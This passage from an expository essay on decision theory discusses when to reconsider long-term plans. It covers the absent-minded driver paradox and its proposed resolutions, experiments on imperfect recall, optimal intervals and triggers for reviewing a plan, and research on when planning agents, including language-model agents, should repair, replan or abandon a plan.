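The driver also needs something to randomise with. Without a die, he wants to leave if his plan is always to continue, and to continue if his plan is always to leave, so he would reject either plan on re-evaluation. Aumann and colleagues didn't think this version particularly interesting, but Piccione and Rubinstein say it shows the paradox at full strength. They argue that rationality concerns choosing from the options one has, and a die may not be one of them. This matters when applying the reply to ordinary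 decisions, because few people would roll a die to decide whether to stay on a project.

### Other views of what the driver controls

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa replaces the driver with two agents who have the same payoffs. Chance decides which of them acts first, each takes the other's behaviour as given, and neither acts twice. If they behave alike, they must each continue with probability 2/3. But they can also behave differently. If one always leaves and the other always continues, they get 4 when the one who continues goes first and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2, which is more than the driver can get with any plan. Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that anybody would think of a drive home as involving two selves, each equally likely to go first. The model is more natural for an organisation whose employees can't consult each other.

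Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, gives the person who reviews a plan slightly more control. She can change what she does now and what she would do in situations that the old plan would never have led to, but not what she will do in situations that it might have led to. Battigalli's reason is that the person relies on a plan to know what to expect as well as what to do. If she later finds herself in a situation that the old plan could have led to, and notices nothing odd, she will assume that she followed it.

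The biologist's two tubes illustrate this. Suppose she had planned to stop if she heard "A", but on Monday she hears "A" and carries on, hoping to pick A on Friday. By Friday she will have forgotten the answer. Since she had planned to carry on only after hearing "B", she will conclude that she heard "B" and pick the wrong tube. So she should stop on Monday. The driver's plan of 2/3 often takes him to the second exit, so he can't change what he will do there, and Battigalli's rule therefore gives the same answer as the reply by Aumann and colleagues.

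Battigalli proves that every best plan passes this test, but some worse plans pass too. The biologist might plan to carry on after hearing "A", pick A on Friday, and stop after hearing "B". That plan averages 2.5 instead of 3. Yet if she hears "B", she will still stop, because she expects that on Friday she would think she had heard "A" and so pick A.

Piccione and Rubinstein think Battigalli's rule suits teams whose members have trouble communicating. It is too strict if the biologist can leave herself an instruction, such as a "pick this one" label on tube A.

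Joseph Halpern lets the driver change what he does at both exits, but has him assume, whenever he reviews the plan, that he is at the first. The driver then faces the same problem as in the bar and gets 2/3 again. Piccione and Rubinstein offer a possible reason for the assumption. If reviewing the plan made the driver want to change it, he would have changed it at the first opportunity, so if he wants to change it now, he must be at the first exit. They don't find this convincing, because the driver should also draw a conclusion when the review leaves him content with his plan. In that case he could just as well be at the second exit.

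In *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, Rabinowicz argues that the driver's situation on the road differs from the one in the bar. Milano and Perea (2024) explain the argument in *Rational updating at the crossroads*. The plan covers what he does at each of two exits, but at any exit he has to allow that he may have already passed one, in which case he can no longer carry out the whole plan. That is why he can value the plan more on the road than in the bar without having undervalued it at the start.

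### Choosing the policy as a whole

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai (2009) asks why Aumann and colleagues needed a new test when the driver could simply remember the best plan, or work it out again at each exit, and follow it.

This is how he would behave under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai favours. An agent following it evaluates complete policies as it would have before it knew anything about its position, and acts on the best one. In the post, a short program represents the road and calls the same decision procedure at each exit, with a fresh random number each time. Choosing how the procedure responds therefore settles what happens at both exits. The average payoff is highest if the procedure returns "exit" for a third of its possible inputs. The calculation does not use the probability of being at the first exit.

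It also works where the test by Aumann and colleagues has trouble. Without a die, the driver should always continue, which gets him to the motel. On the road with the swamp, he should also always continue, which gets him home. A commenter on the post complains that this isn't satisfying as an account of what to believe. The driver surely has some opinion about which exit he is at, and one would expect that opinion to affect what he should do there.

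A driver who works out the best policy again at every exit is reconsidering continually, but he reaches the same plan each time because he compares whole trips, starting from the bar. So he can keep a plan and still reconsider it. His plan could change if he compared only what might still happen from where he is now.

### An answer of about 0.53

Almost everyone who replied to Piccione and Rubinstein argued that the driver should continue with probability 2/3. Milano and Perea use the same payoffs but conclude that the probability should be √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. They reject the usual view that the driver learns nothing on the road.

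In their model, the driver considers both where the trip will end and what time it is. There are three possible endings and two periods, which makes six combinations. He assumes that within each trip he is equally likely to be in either period. When he sees an exit, he can rule out one combination, in which it is the second period and he has already left at the first exit. He updates on this in the ordinary way. If he continues with probability π at each exit, he then expects

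(8π − 6π²) / (1 + π),

which is highest when π is about 0.53.

When Piccione and Rubinstein's driver considers a new plan, he still uses the 3/5 chance of being at the first exit that he calculated from his old plan. In Milano and Perea's calculation, that chance changes with the plan he is considering, because he assumes he continues with the same probability at every exit, including any he has already passed.

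A commenter under Wei Dai's post derives the same formula and rejects it. The formula counts a trip twice if it passes both exits, but the driver is paid only once. Over 81 trips, he earns 108 and reaches 135 exits with the plan of 2/3, compared with about 103 and about 124 exits with 0.53. His average payoff, counted once for each exit he reaches, rises from 1.6 to about 1.67, but he earns less because he makes fewer of the long trips that the average counts twice.

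Milano and Perea defend their way of updating with an argument about bets. Suppose someone offers the driver one bet in the bar and another at every exit, both on whether he will avoid the disastrous area. The exit bet comes up twice on any trip that passes the first exit. They prove that he avoids accepting a set of these bets that guarantees a loss if and only if his odds of a safe trip are twice as high at an exit as in the bar.

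This is a good argument for what he should believe, but it doesn't favour 0.53 over 2/3. With the plan of 2/3, his odds of a safe trip are 2 to 1 when he is in the bar, and 4 to 1 when he is at an exit and believes with probability 3/5 that it is the first. So a driver who keeps the old plan also passes the betting test.

Milano and Perea think that if the driver is free to choose on the road, it isn't rational for him to commit in the bar to either 2/3 or 0.53. If he commits to 2/3, he will regret it at an exit, and if he commits to 0.53, he chooses something that he considers worse at the time. If somebody makes him choose in the bar and stops him from changing his mind, he should choose 2/3.

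Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, traces the whole paradox to how the driver forms his beliefs. The same issue arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter wakes someone once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and makes her forget each waking. "Thirders" say that when she wakes she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because a third of all wakings follow heads, while "halfers" say 1/2. A thirder driver gives a trip more weight if it passes more exits, whereas a halfer driver gives it the same total weight however many it passes. Schwarz argues that the paradox disappears for the halfer driver, because the plan is worth the same to him in the bar and at an exit.

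The table sets out what each account lets the driver change and believe when he comes to an exit.

| Account | What he can change | What he believes about where he is | Chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccione and Rubinstein's recalculation | His choice here and at the next exit | First exit with probability 1/(1 + the old chance) | 4/9 |
| Aumann and colleagues | His choice here | First exit with probability 1/(1 + the old chance) | 2/3 |
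| Gilboa | One agent's choice, with the other agent's fixed | That he may be the agent who acts first or second | 2/3 |
| Battigalli | His choice here, and any in situations the plan rules out | First exit with probability 1/(1 + the old chance) | 2/3 |
| Halpern | His choice here and at the next exit | That this is the first exit | 2/3 |
| Wei Dai | The policy for both exits | Makes no use of this belief | 2/3 |
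| Milano and Perea | A single chance for both exits | First exit with probability 1/(1 + the new chance) | 0.53 |

We shouldn't give too much weight to the agreement on 2/3, because these accounts reach it from incompatible assumptions. Small changes to the problem can also end the agreement. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board varies which exits the driver can tell apart and constructs a case in which the best plan fails Aumann and colleagues' test. Piccione and Rubinstein think there are several reasonable ways to analyse the example, and that theorists can at most clarify the logic of each.

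### What people do when they can't remember

Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, tested whether people change their plans in the driver's position. They had 144 students in Jena make choices about road maps on a computer. Each map had two exits and showed the payoffs for taking each exit and for driving past both. In ten of the fourteen sets of payoffs, the second exit was worth the most, as it is for the driver.

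The students first made a plan for each map by filling an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue". The computer drew from that urn at both exits. Afterwards they saw every map twice, at different times, and filled one urn for the first exit and another for the second. They saw each map again even if the first draw had been "exit", though the second urn then did not affect the payoff.

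To make the students forget, the experimenters overloaded them with 144 decisions. They showed each of 72 maps twice and used each set of payoffs on four background colours. This worked fairly well. After adjusting for a tendency to continue less as the session went on, students gave continuing a probability only two or three percentage points higher the first time they saw a map than the second. When the experimenters asked some students to bet on which exit they were at, those students chose the safest bet 85% of the time.

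For half the students, the computer assigned their two urns to the two exits in random order, so even a student with a perfect memory couldn't tell which exit an urn would apply to.

In all four versions of the experiment, students on average continued less often than they had planned on each of the ten driver-like sets of payoffs. Their chance of continuing was 69% of what they had planned in the groups who had to rely on memory, and 85% in the groups with random assignment. Of these forty comparisons, 37 were statistically significant at the 10% level and 35 at the 5% level.

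One set used the driver's own payoffs multiplied by ten, so the best plan was again to continue with probability 2/3. These are the average chances of continuing.

| Group | Planned | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on memory, guessed which exit | 78% | 44% |
| Relied on memory, didn't guess | 77% | 53% |
| Random assignment, guessed which exit | 74% | 69% |
| Random assignment, didn't guess | 80% | 76% |

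So the inconsistency is real and is in the direction that Piccione and Rubinstein predicted, but it is less clear that their reasoning produced it. In the random-assignment group who had to guess which exit they were at, students with this map chose to continue with a probability of 75% if they guessed the first exit and 59% if they guessed the second, although their guesses were no more accurate than coin tosses. On another map, where leaving at the first exit was best, students planned to continue with a probability of only 2%. On the road they raised this to 23%, apparently because continuing would have been right at the second exit. Levati and colleagues suggest that people sometimes behave as though they know which exit they are at.

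Everyone also planned first and drove afterwards, in sessions of about two hours, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference. Carelessness doesn't explain it well, since careless choices should drift towards 50%. On the map where the best plan was to continue a quarter of the time, students planned to continue around 40% of the time but did so only around 30% of the time when driving, which is further from 50%.

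The experiment also doesn't show that changing the plan was a mistake. On the map with the driver's payoffs, the students had planned to continue too often. With random assignment, their later choices were on average closer to 2/3 than their plans had been. The groups who relied on memory overcorrected and continued too rarely.

### Why the passenger can decide differently on the way

The forgetful passenger would lose $5 on average by buying his $30 ticket at the start, but at an intersection he expects to gain about $3.33 by buying it. Aumann and colleagues point out that his change of mind isn't another case of someone abandoning a plan, though it looks like one.

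If the driver plans at the start what to do at the intersections, he will plan to buy a ticket at each. When he reaches one, he still wants to buy a ticket, whatever he does at the other, so the plan and the action agree. But buying at the start is different from buying on the way. A ticket is a bad buy at the first intersection and a good one at the second, and buying at the start is like buying when he is certain to be at the first. So the chance to stop and decide on the way changes what is best for him.

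Absentmindedness isn't necessary for this. In another of their examples, the passenger never confuses two points on the same path and forgets only part of what he knew. A $100 prize is worth $33.33 to him at the start, and he can be sure it will later be worth $50.

Something similar can happen when a person looks back over her reviews of long projects. Suppose the biologist has started ten projects and reviewed each monthly. She dropped five at the first review and kept the other five going for ten months. Of her 55 reviews, 50 were of projects that lasted. If she judges a new project by how her reviews usually turn out, she will be far too confident in it, because only half of her projects lasted. She should count projects, for the same reason that the driver should count trips.

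### What carries over to long-term goals

The driver does better with a fixed plan than with one particular kind of re-evaluation. But the example doesn't support a general rule against reconsidering, because he can compare whole policies at every exit without doing any worse.

The puzzle also leaves out unexpected news, which is the main reason to reconsider a long-term goal. Suppose the driver hears on the radio, just after setting out, that roadworks have closed the second exit. He can no longer get home, but if he always continues he will reach the motel, which is worth 1. If he keeps to his old plan, he will leave at the first exit a third of the time and average only 2/3.

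The problem also depends on the driver forgetting. If he could mark his dashboard at the first exit, he would continue there, leave at the second, and get 4 every night. The mark would raise his expected payoff by 8/3, far more than the difference between any two plans that theorists have proposed for him. Levati and colleagues mention that two of their mothers take blood-pressure pills every day and often can't remember whether they have taken today's. A pillbox with a compartment for each day would help them more than any theory of how to choose without remembering.

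It is reasonable to infer that written reasons for a goal would serve much the same purpose, though neither the theory nor the experiment tests this. Suppose that in her third year the biologist begins to suspect that no single gene explains how the bacterium survives drying out. She thinks she has worried about this before, but she can't remember when or what she concluded. If she has kept a dated page for each review, she can look it up. She may find that she raised the same doubt in her second year and answered it with an experiment that still stands, or that her answer depended on a result she has since withdrawn.

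The page needs to include her reasons as well as her decision. If she writes only "carry on", she can follow the note later, like the label on the tube, but she can't tell whether it still makes sense. It would also help to write down what she expects to happen by the next review and what would change her mind, because her memory of what she expected may shift to fit what happened.

Writing down her reasons only protects her against forgetting them. In her December slump, she may read the page, remember everything and still find the safer project more attractive. The page may also be too optimistic if she wrote it in a good week. Some groups have the driver's problem and no easy way to fix it. If a foundation sends a different officer to review her grant each year, and nobody passes on the files, each officer is like the driver, who can't tell which exit he has reached. The foundation would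 probably do better to choose one rule in advance, by comparing how whole grants turn out, than to let each officer work out a new one.

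## How long to wait between reviews

The absent-minded driver can recalculate at every exit without losing any time, but the biologist needs two working days to compare her project properly with the alternatives. She has to reread her notebook, find out what other laboratories have published, talk to her colleague and work out what each option would involve. She therefore needs to know how long to wait before the next review.

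### Balancing two costs

Suppose a review takes *c* hours and leaves her with the best plan available at the time. Assume that as circumstances change, the hours she wastes each week by keeping that plan, compared with switching to the best one available, grow by *a* for every week since the review. If *a* is 0.5, a plan she reviewed four weeks ago wastes 2 hours a week, and one she reviewed ten weeks ago wastes 5.

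If she holds a review every *T* weeks, reviewing takes up *c*/*T* hours a week on average. The waste rises steadily from nothing to *aT* hours a week just before the next review, so it averages *aT*/2. Her total cost per week is therefore

*c*/*T* + *aT*/2.

The slope of this curve is −*c*/*T*² + *a*/2, which is zero when *T*² = 2*c*/*a*. So the best interval is

*T* = √(2*c*/*a*).

With 16 hours a review and *a* = 0.5, this is √64, or 8 weeks. Here is what some other intervals would cost her.

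| Weeks between reviews | Hours a week spent reviewing | Hours a week wasted on an old plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.25 | 16.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 16 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 26 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The two losses of time are equal at the best interval, so she can roughly check her own interval without the formula. If she spends far more time on reviews than they save her, she should hold them less often.

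She also doesn't need to know *c* or *a* very accurately. Waiting twice as long as she should, or half as long, raises the total by only a quarter. Because of the square root, she would have to be wrong about *a* by a factor of four to make a mistake that large. Fischbach's rule of spending 10% of one's time on stepping back would give her a two-day review every four weeks, and she would lose only one hour a week more than on the best schedule. But the Monday comparisons, if she did them properly, would take 40% of a 40-hour week. Her technician may prefer her present schedule of June and December, but with it she loses about 3 hours a week more than she would by reviewing every 8 weeks.

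The interval depends heavily on the kind of decision. For someone whose review means two weeks of job applications, *c* is 80 hours. If her options also change ten times more slowly than the biologist's, so that *a* is 0.05, she should wait about 57 weeks. When Lawsen advised Rodriguez to work for fixed terms, she had never stayed in a job that long. If a review took no time, the formula would give an interval of zero, which means reconsidering continually.

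Reviews should be evenly spaced as long as *a* stays the same. Two intervals of 8 weeks waste 32 hours in total, while one of 4 weeks and one of 12 waste 40, because the longer interval adds more waste than the shorter one removes. But *a* often changes during a project. If the biologist's plan goes out of date four times as fast in the first few months, when she is still finding out which methods work, she should start with reviews every 4 weeks and later move to every 8.

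### Waiting for a trigger instead of a date

If the biologist reviews her plan on a fixed eight-week schedule, she will sometimes spend two days on a review when hardly anything has changed. At other times the plan will be badly out of date by the third week, and she will follow it for another five. She could avoid both problems by reviewing the plan only when it is far enough out of date.

Control engineers have a similar problem with machines that drift away from a target. They can correct the machine at regular intervals or wait until the error reaches some limit. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) compares these policies for an error that drifts randomly and is always as likely to go up as down. The expected square of the error grows by one unit per unit of time, and a correction resets the error to zero.

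If the engineers make a correction every *h* units of time, the expected squared error rises linearly from 0 to *h* between corrections, so it averages *h*/2. This matches the assumption about the biologist if the time she wastes is proportional to the square of the gap between her plan and the best one.

Now suppose the engineers correct the error whenever it reaches *d* in either direction. The squared error is then *d*², and since it grows on average by one unit per unit of time, the average wait is also *d*². Between corrections, the error's probability density is highest at zero and falls linearly to nothing at *d* and −*d*, so the average squared error is *d*²/6. If the engineers choose *d* so that the average wait is *h*, they make as many corrections as before, but the average squared error is *h*/6 instead of *h*/2.

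So for the same number of corrections, a trigger cuts the average squared error to a third, purely through better timing. With fixed intervals, about two-thirds of the corrections come while the error is still smaller than *d*, and the rest come when it is already larger.

Åström and Bernhardsson also give a ratio of 4.7, which compares the trigger with ordinary digital control, where a constant push is applied throughout each interval instead of the error being reset at once. The ratio of 3 is the relevant one for the biologist because she can switch to the best plan as soon as she has found it. They also found that the trigger has a bigger advantage when errors compound and corrections are rare. The biologist's errors might compound if one bad protocol spoiled everything she built on it.

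According to *Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information* (2026), later studies proved that for purely random drift, sampling whenever the deviation reaches a fixed size is optimal if the average number of samples is capped and one relies on the last sample until the next.

If the biologist could use such a trigger and still reviewed her plan every 8 weeks on average, she would spend 2 hours a week on reviews and waste about 0.7, for a total of 2.7 instead of 4. She could do slightly better by raising the limit that triggers a review. Her total is *c*/*T* + *aT*/6, where *T* is the average wait. This is lowest at *T* = √(6*c*/*a*), or about 14 weeks, when the total is about 2.3 hours a week. She would then keep a plan until it wastes about 7 hours a week before reviewing it.

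A trigger saves less if waste grows more slowly with the gap. If waste were proportional to the gap rather than to its square, a trigger would reduce it by a little over a third at the same review frequency, instead of by two-thirds.

### What watching may cost

These figures leave out the time spent watching for the trigger. The biologist loses 4 hours a week with the best fixed schedule and 2.3 with the best trigger, so the trigger is better only if watching for it takes less than 1.7 hours a week, or about 20 minutes each working day. If she spends an hour a day checking whether a review is due, she would do better to review on fixed dates and not check in between.

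The biologist can save time by watching less often. Åström and Bernhardsson note that checking at short fixed intervals, and acting only if the error is over the limit, is more realistic than watching constantly and works nearly as well if the checks are frequent compared with the corrections. Checking once a week instead of constantly raises her weekly total from 2.3 to about 2.4 hours, not counting the time spent checking. If each check takes half an hour, the total is 2.9 hours, still well below 4.

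A bigger difficulty is that she can't measure her error directly, as the engineers can. Her error is the gap between her plan and the best alternative, and measuring it would take the two-day review she is trying to avoid. Monitoring shows her only how her own plan is going. She can count failed runs, missed deadlines or mutants tested, but these won't always rise and fall with the gap. Her project could be going well when somebody invents a technique that makes it pointless. Under these assumptions, monitoring is therefore worth at most 1.7 hours a week to her, and less when the signal is imperfect.

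The case for a trigger is much stronger if she fears a single conspicuous event. Suppose her plan stays the best one until another laboratory publishes part of the answer, and the chance of that is 1 in 50 each week. After that, she wastes 25 hours of work a week until she notices. The event is more likely to have happened the longer she waits to look, so her expected waste again grows by about 0.5 hours a week for each week that passes, and she loses about 4 hours a week on a fixed schedule, as before. But if she sees the paper on the day it comes out, she needs a review only about once in 50 weeks, which averages 0.3 hours a week. She could then spend up to three and a half hours a week watching for the paper and still lose less time than on a fixed schedule. An automatic alert for papers on her bacterium would take her almost no time.

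Triggers therefore work better for events that are easy to see, and scheduled reviews for slow changes that nobody would notice without making the comparison. If she uses both, she can schedule the reviews further apart, because she no longer relies on them to catch emergencies.

Changing a plan takes time and effort, as does finding out whether to change it. In some economic models of how firms set prices, a firm pays once to find out its best price and again to print new price lists. The firm does best to check its price from time to time and change it only if it is far enough from the best price. It also checks again sooner if the last check showed that the price was close to needing a change. Similarly, if the biologist compares the projects in March and finds hers only slightly ahead, she might hold the next review after four weeks instead of eight.

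### Artificial agents in a changing world

Researchers who build artificial agents have tested schedules like these in simulations. Planning takes time, and the world can change while an agent is planning or carrying out an old plan.

In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) described a test for such programs that simulates a robot in an unpredictably changing world and lets the experimenter adjust both. They hypothesized that the best strategy for deciding when to think would depend largely on the robot's world. In the simplified version that later researchers used, the robot moves around a grid and scores points by reaching holes, which appear and disappear.

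In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used the test to compare agents that differ in how often they reconsider. A bold agent carries out its whole plan before reconsidering, and a cautious agent reconsiders before every move. How well each did depended on how fast the world changed.

Ten years later, Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, ran bold and cautious agents on a grid 20 squares wide. They did 25 runs of 15,000 time steps for each setting. They varied how fast the world changed, on a scale from 1 to 80, and whether each act of planning took 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps. They scored each agent by the share of available points it won.

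When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, and the cautious agent did better once the speed of change passed about 28. The bold agent does worse in a fast world because it keeps walking towards holes that have gone. The result for slow worlds is more surprising, because reconsidering took no time and, by the argument from free evidence, shouldn't have done any harm. Schut and Wooldridge say only that it is natural to stick with a plan if the world is unlikely to change. Another possible explanation is that their agents always headed for the nearest hole without considering where they would go next. Choosing again leads an agent back to the best plan only if it looks ahead to the end.

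When planning took four steps, the delay hurt the cautious agent most, because it spent four steps planning for every step it moved. The biologist's weekly review has the same problem.

Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent that decides when to reconsider. They started from Russell and Wefald's general principle that an agent should treat thinking as one more action and do it only when the expected benefit outweighs the time it takes. Working this out exactly can take longer than the thinking it is meant to save, so they used a shortcut. The agent divides the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of new holes it estimates have appeared since it last deliberated. If its current hole is closer than the result, it keeps going. Otherwise, it reconsiders.

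Suppose the average distance is 10 squares. An agent that is 10 squares from its hole will reconsider as soon as it thinks one new hole has appeared, since there is a fair chance the new one is closer. An agent that is 2 squares away will wait until it thinks five have appeared. So an agent becomes more committed as it gets closer to finishing, which is sensible for people too.

The adaptive agent doesn't see new holes appear, so it estimates their number from the world's known rate of change and the time that has passed. It therefore reviews its plan more on a schedule than in response to events, but the interval between reviews is shorter when the world changes quickly and longer when the goal is near.

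When planning took no time, the adaptive agent scored higher than both other agents at every speed. When planning took a long time, it scored about the same as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge conclude that it still did better overall. That is true if making fewer moves is an advantage, but on points alone the bold agent did as well without any rule for deciding when to think.

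One of their findings seems to contradict the interval formula. The formula recommends longer intervals when reviews take more time, but the adaptive agent reconsidered sooner when planning took longer. They explain that the world can change more during longer planning, which is a real effect that the formula ignores. But their rule for Tileworld also doesn't subtract planning time, so the agent accounts for changes in the world but not for the time it will spend replanning. The result therefore doesn't show that people should review more often when reviews take longer.

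They also gave the agent the correct rate of change, which stayed constant throughout a run. A person has to estimate this rate, and it may change, but a fairly poor estimate of *a* does little harm.

Another approach is to favour the current goal but limit how long it may take. Rens and Moodley (2018), in *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching*, describe an agent whose desire for each goal grows while the goal is unsatisfied. The goals it wants most become its intentions. Current intentions take precedence, because the agent might otherwise switch back and forth as its desires change. In their example, an agent plans to watch a film and then eat a snack. During the film it increasingly wants to go home, but it still goes for the snack first. If somebody has stolen its wallet, though, it will fail to get a snack for so long that it drops the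 intention and goes home. The agent can notice this lack of progress without comparing its goals again. Rens and Moodley's simulations suggest that the design is workable but don't show how long the limit should be.

### Repairing, replanning or giving up

Agents built on language models now face this problem in ordinary use. An agent booking a trip may find that the airline has cancelled a flight or that a website has stopped accepting its requests. According to *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026), current systems mostly follow conventions, such as retrying a fixed number of times or replanning after every disturbance.

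Tewari reports that Yuan and colleagues found no single best approach in a 2026 benchmark. They disrupted the itineraries of travel-planning agents and compared full replanning with two kinds of repair, which change only part of the plan. Repair kept 86–92% of the itinerary, while replanning kept 57–65%. Replanning succeeded more often only when several things went wrong at once and the strongest model did the replanning. When that model faced a single disruption, replanning and repair succeeded equally often, but repair changed the itinerary only a sixth as much.

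Tewari's preprint, dated November 2026 and not peer reviewed, sets out a mathematical theory of when to hold a plan and when to reconsider it. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses that he may hold investments that the paper's themes could affect.

In his model, an agent whose plan has broken can repair it, make a new one or abandon the goal. The biologist could fix the drying chamber, compare proteins instead of disabling genes, or accept her colleague's offer. The choice depends on how much of the remaining plan is damaged, counting every step that relied on a broken one. If she has ten steps left and each depends on the one before, a break at a random step affects 5.5 of them on average. If she can arrange them as two separate chains of five, the average falls to 3. So how she arranges her plan partly determines how often she will have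 to replace it.

As the damage gets deeper, repair takes more effort and the repaired plan gets worse compared with a new one. Making a new plan takes the same effort however deep the damage is. But a new plan usually differs more from the old one, which matters if other people rely on the old one. Tewari represents this with a penalty for each change. The table gives the agent's total loss under each option, using the numbers from his baseline example, in which the plan has 30 steps left.

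| Share of the plan damaged | Repair, if changes are free to others | New plan, if changes are free to others | Repair, if each change costs others 0.25 | New plan, if each change costs others 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 3 | 2.0 | 9 |
| 50% | 5.4 | 3 | 6.4 | 9 |
| 80% | 10.3 | 3 | 11.8 | 9 |

The agent should replace the plan once about a third of it is damaged, or wait until about two-thirds is damaged if others rely on it. If the penalty for a change is above about 0.67, the agent should never choose a new plan over a repair, however bad the damage. It should abandon the goal if doing so is worth more than repairing or replacing the plan.

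The agent may not know how deep the damage is, and measuring it takes resources. Tewari shows that measuring can help only if the result might fall on either side of the threshold, just as an opinion poll helps Phil only if it could change whether he runs for the Senate. If the damage is certain to be deep and a new plan is better than giving up, the agent should replan without measuring it. An agent that always faces damage like this loses nothing by following the convention of always replanning.

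#### The band of inaction

In a second version of the model, small disruptions keep arriving and the plan gradually gets worse. At each step, the agent can also carry on with the plan as it is. Tewari proves that if every revision sets the agent back by at least some fixed amount, and the goal is worth pursuing at all, there is a range of damage within which the agent should leave the plan alone. Economists call this range a band of inaction. Within it, the agent is right to follow a plan that it would never choose if it were starting again.

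The biologist's trigger already has such a band, since she keeps her plan until it wastes about 7 hours a week. If it were wasting 5, a friend could correctly tell her that a better plan existed, but she would still be right not to spend two days looking for it.

Tewari solved the model on a computer for 25 random sets of numbers, and in 22 of them the band was wider when disruptions were more frequent. A wider band can still go with more frequent reviews when the world changes faster. Suppose the gap between the biologist's plan and the best plan starts to drift so much faster that *a* rises from 0.5 to 2. With her best trigger, she then reviews every 7 weeks on average instead of every 14, but she waits until her plan wastes about 14 hours a week instead of 7. She reaches this higher limit sooner because the gap grows faster. The limit is higher because a revised plan won't stay good for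 long, so she shouldn't revise until she needs to badly.

Tewari also assumes that each repair makes the plan a little harder to work with, as happens with old software. If this difficulty eventually outweighs the extra work of making a new plan, the agent should repair the plan a limited number of times and then replace it. If the difficulty levels off before that, it may be best to keep repairing the plan forever. Tewari acknowledges that the result may not hold for repairs that also tidy up the plan.

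#### If making a new plan costs nothing

Language models are reducing the work needed to produce a new plan. Tewari argues that as this work falls to zero, the only reason left to keep a damaged plan is that others rely on it. An agent that ignores this reliance will replace its plan at almost every disturbance. He therefore recommends that designers penalize agents for each change to a plan, according to how much the change disrupts other people.

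Tewari qualifies this. If small repairs also take no effort and leave the plan as good as a new one, the agent has no reason to replace it, so it may keep repairing minor damage even when nobody else is affected.

The claim also depends on what the model leaves out. Tewari defines a new plan as the best one available, so an agent that can get one without effort should adopt it, unless switching causes harm. The model's agent remembers what it has done, always wants the same things and judges every plan correctly. The driver keeps to his plan because he can't tell which exit he has reached, and the biologist has reason to keep hers in December because she is exhausted. Nobody else has to rely on either of them. A person may also mistake an unlucky month for damage to the plan. Even if a program could write the biologist a new plan in a second, she would still have these reasons not to adopt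 one every Monday.

Reviewing a plan may take no time or effort even when changing it would. A person in that position should review her plan as often as she likes but seldom change it. A designer who wants a reliable agent can let it reconsider its plans, as long as it takes into account all the effort and losses a change would involve.

The theory has little empirical support. Tewari checked his proofs with about 1.6 million numerical evaluations and found no violations, but this tests only whether the conclusions follow from the assumptions. He ran no experiments on working agents and didn't fit the model to any data. In the travel benchmark, repair did well after small disruptions and replanning did well after large ones, which broadly fits the theory. Nobody has tested his prediction that agents will discard their plans more often as planning takes fewer resources.

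## How much experience a revision needs

The agent in Tewari's model always judges its plan correctly, but the biologist has to judge hers from results that depend partly on chance. The failed runs in March may have been bad luck. Even if she reviews her plan on the right date, she may reach the wrong conclusion because she has too few results.

### Why one bad month says little

Suppose she and her colleague score their progress each month on the same scale, and she subtracts the colleague's score from hers. The difference varies with luck, and its standard deviation measures how far it typically differs from its average. If her project is better by an average of 0.2 standard deviations a month, luck typically changes the monthly difference by about five times her real advantage.

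Over several months, good and bad luck partly cancel. If each month's luck is independent of the last, the average difference over *n* months has a standard deviation 1/√*n* as large as the monthly one. If luck also follows a bell curve, the chance that her project looks worse overall is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of −0.2√*n*.

| Months of results | Chance that the better project looks worse |
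|---|---|
| 1 | 42% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 12 | 24% |
| 25 | 16% |
| 60 | 6% |
| 100 | 2% |

So her results from March are little more informative than a coin toss. Even with results from all five years of her project, she would draw the wrong conclusion 6% of the time. The three failed runs may also share a single cause, such as the wrong setting on the drying chamber, in which case they count as one piece of bad luck instead of three.

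The time she needs to detect an advantage is inversely proportional to its square. An advantage half as large takes four times as long, while an advantage of a full standard deviation would be as clear after 4 months as this one is after 100. But she also loses less each month from a wrong choice when the projects are nearly equal.

She may also be able to run an experiment that gives her better evidence, instead of waiting for more. In her decision tree, a failed pilot screen lowers her chance of solving the problem from 45% to 10%, which divides the odds by about 7.4. If she were using monthly scores to decide whether her project was better or worse by 0.2, she would need about 25 typical months to shift the odds that much.

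### Looking often and acting too soon

Now suppose the two projects are equally good, and she switches or commits for good as soon as a statistical test finds a difference. If she tests once at the 5% level, she has a 5% chance of a false alarm, which is a difference produced by luck alone. If she tests ten times, at equal intervals as the results build up, her chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

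Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated such rates in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*. Five looks give a false-alarm rate of about 14%, and twenty give about 25%. Ten unrelated tests would give 40%, but her rate rises more slowly because each of her tests includes all the earlier results. If she could go on testing forever, she would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

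Someone who switches whenever the other project has the better record so far does even worse. If her own project is better by 0.2 standard deviations, she has a 42% chance of leaving it after the first month and about a 75% chance of leaving it eventually. If she waited 25 months and compared the records once, the chance would be 16%.

She could respond to this by looking less often, or she could keep looking and demand stronger evidence before she acts. A Bayesian, who starts with probabilities and updates them by conditionalization, naturally does the second. Suppose she begins by thinking it equally likely that her project is better or worse by 0.2 standard deviations. A month in which it falls behind by one standard deviation lowers the probability that it is better from 50% to 40%. If she had begun at 80%, it would fall to 73%. Even at 40%, she may do better to wait for more results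 if she couldn't return to the project after switching. Good's theorem still applies to her monthly look, provided the look is free and she trusts how she will use what she learns.

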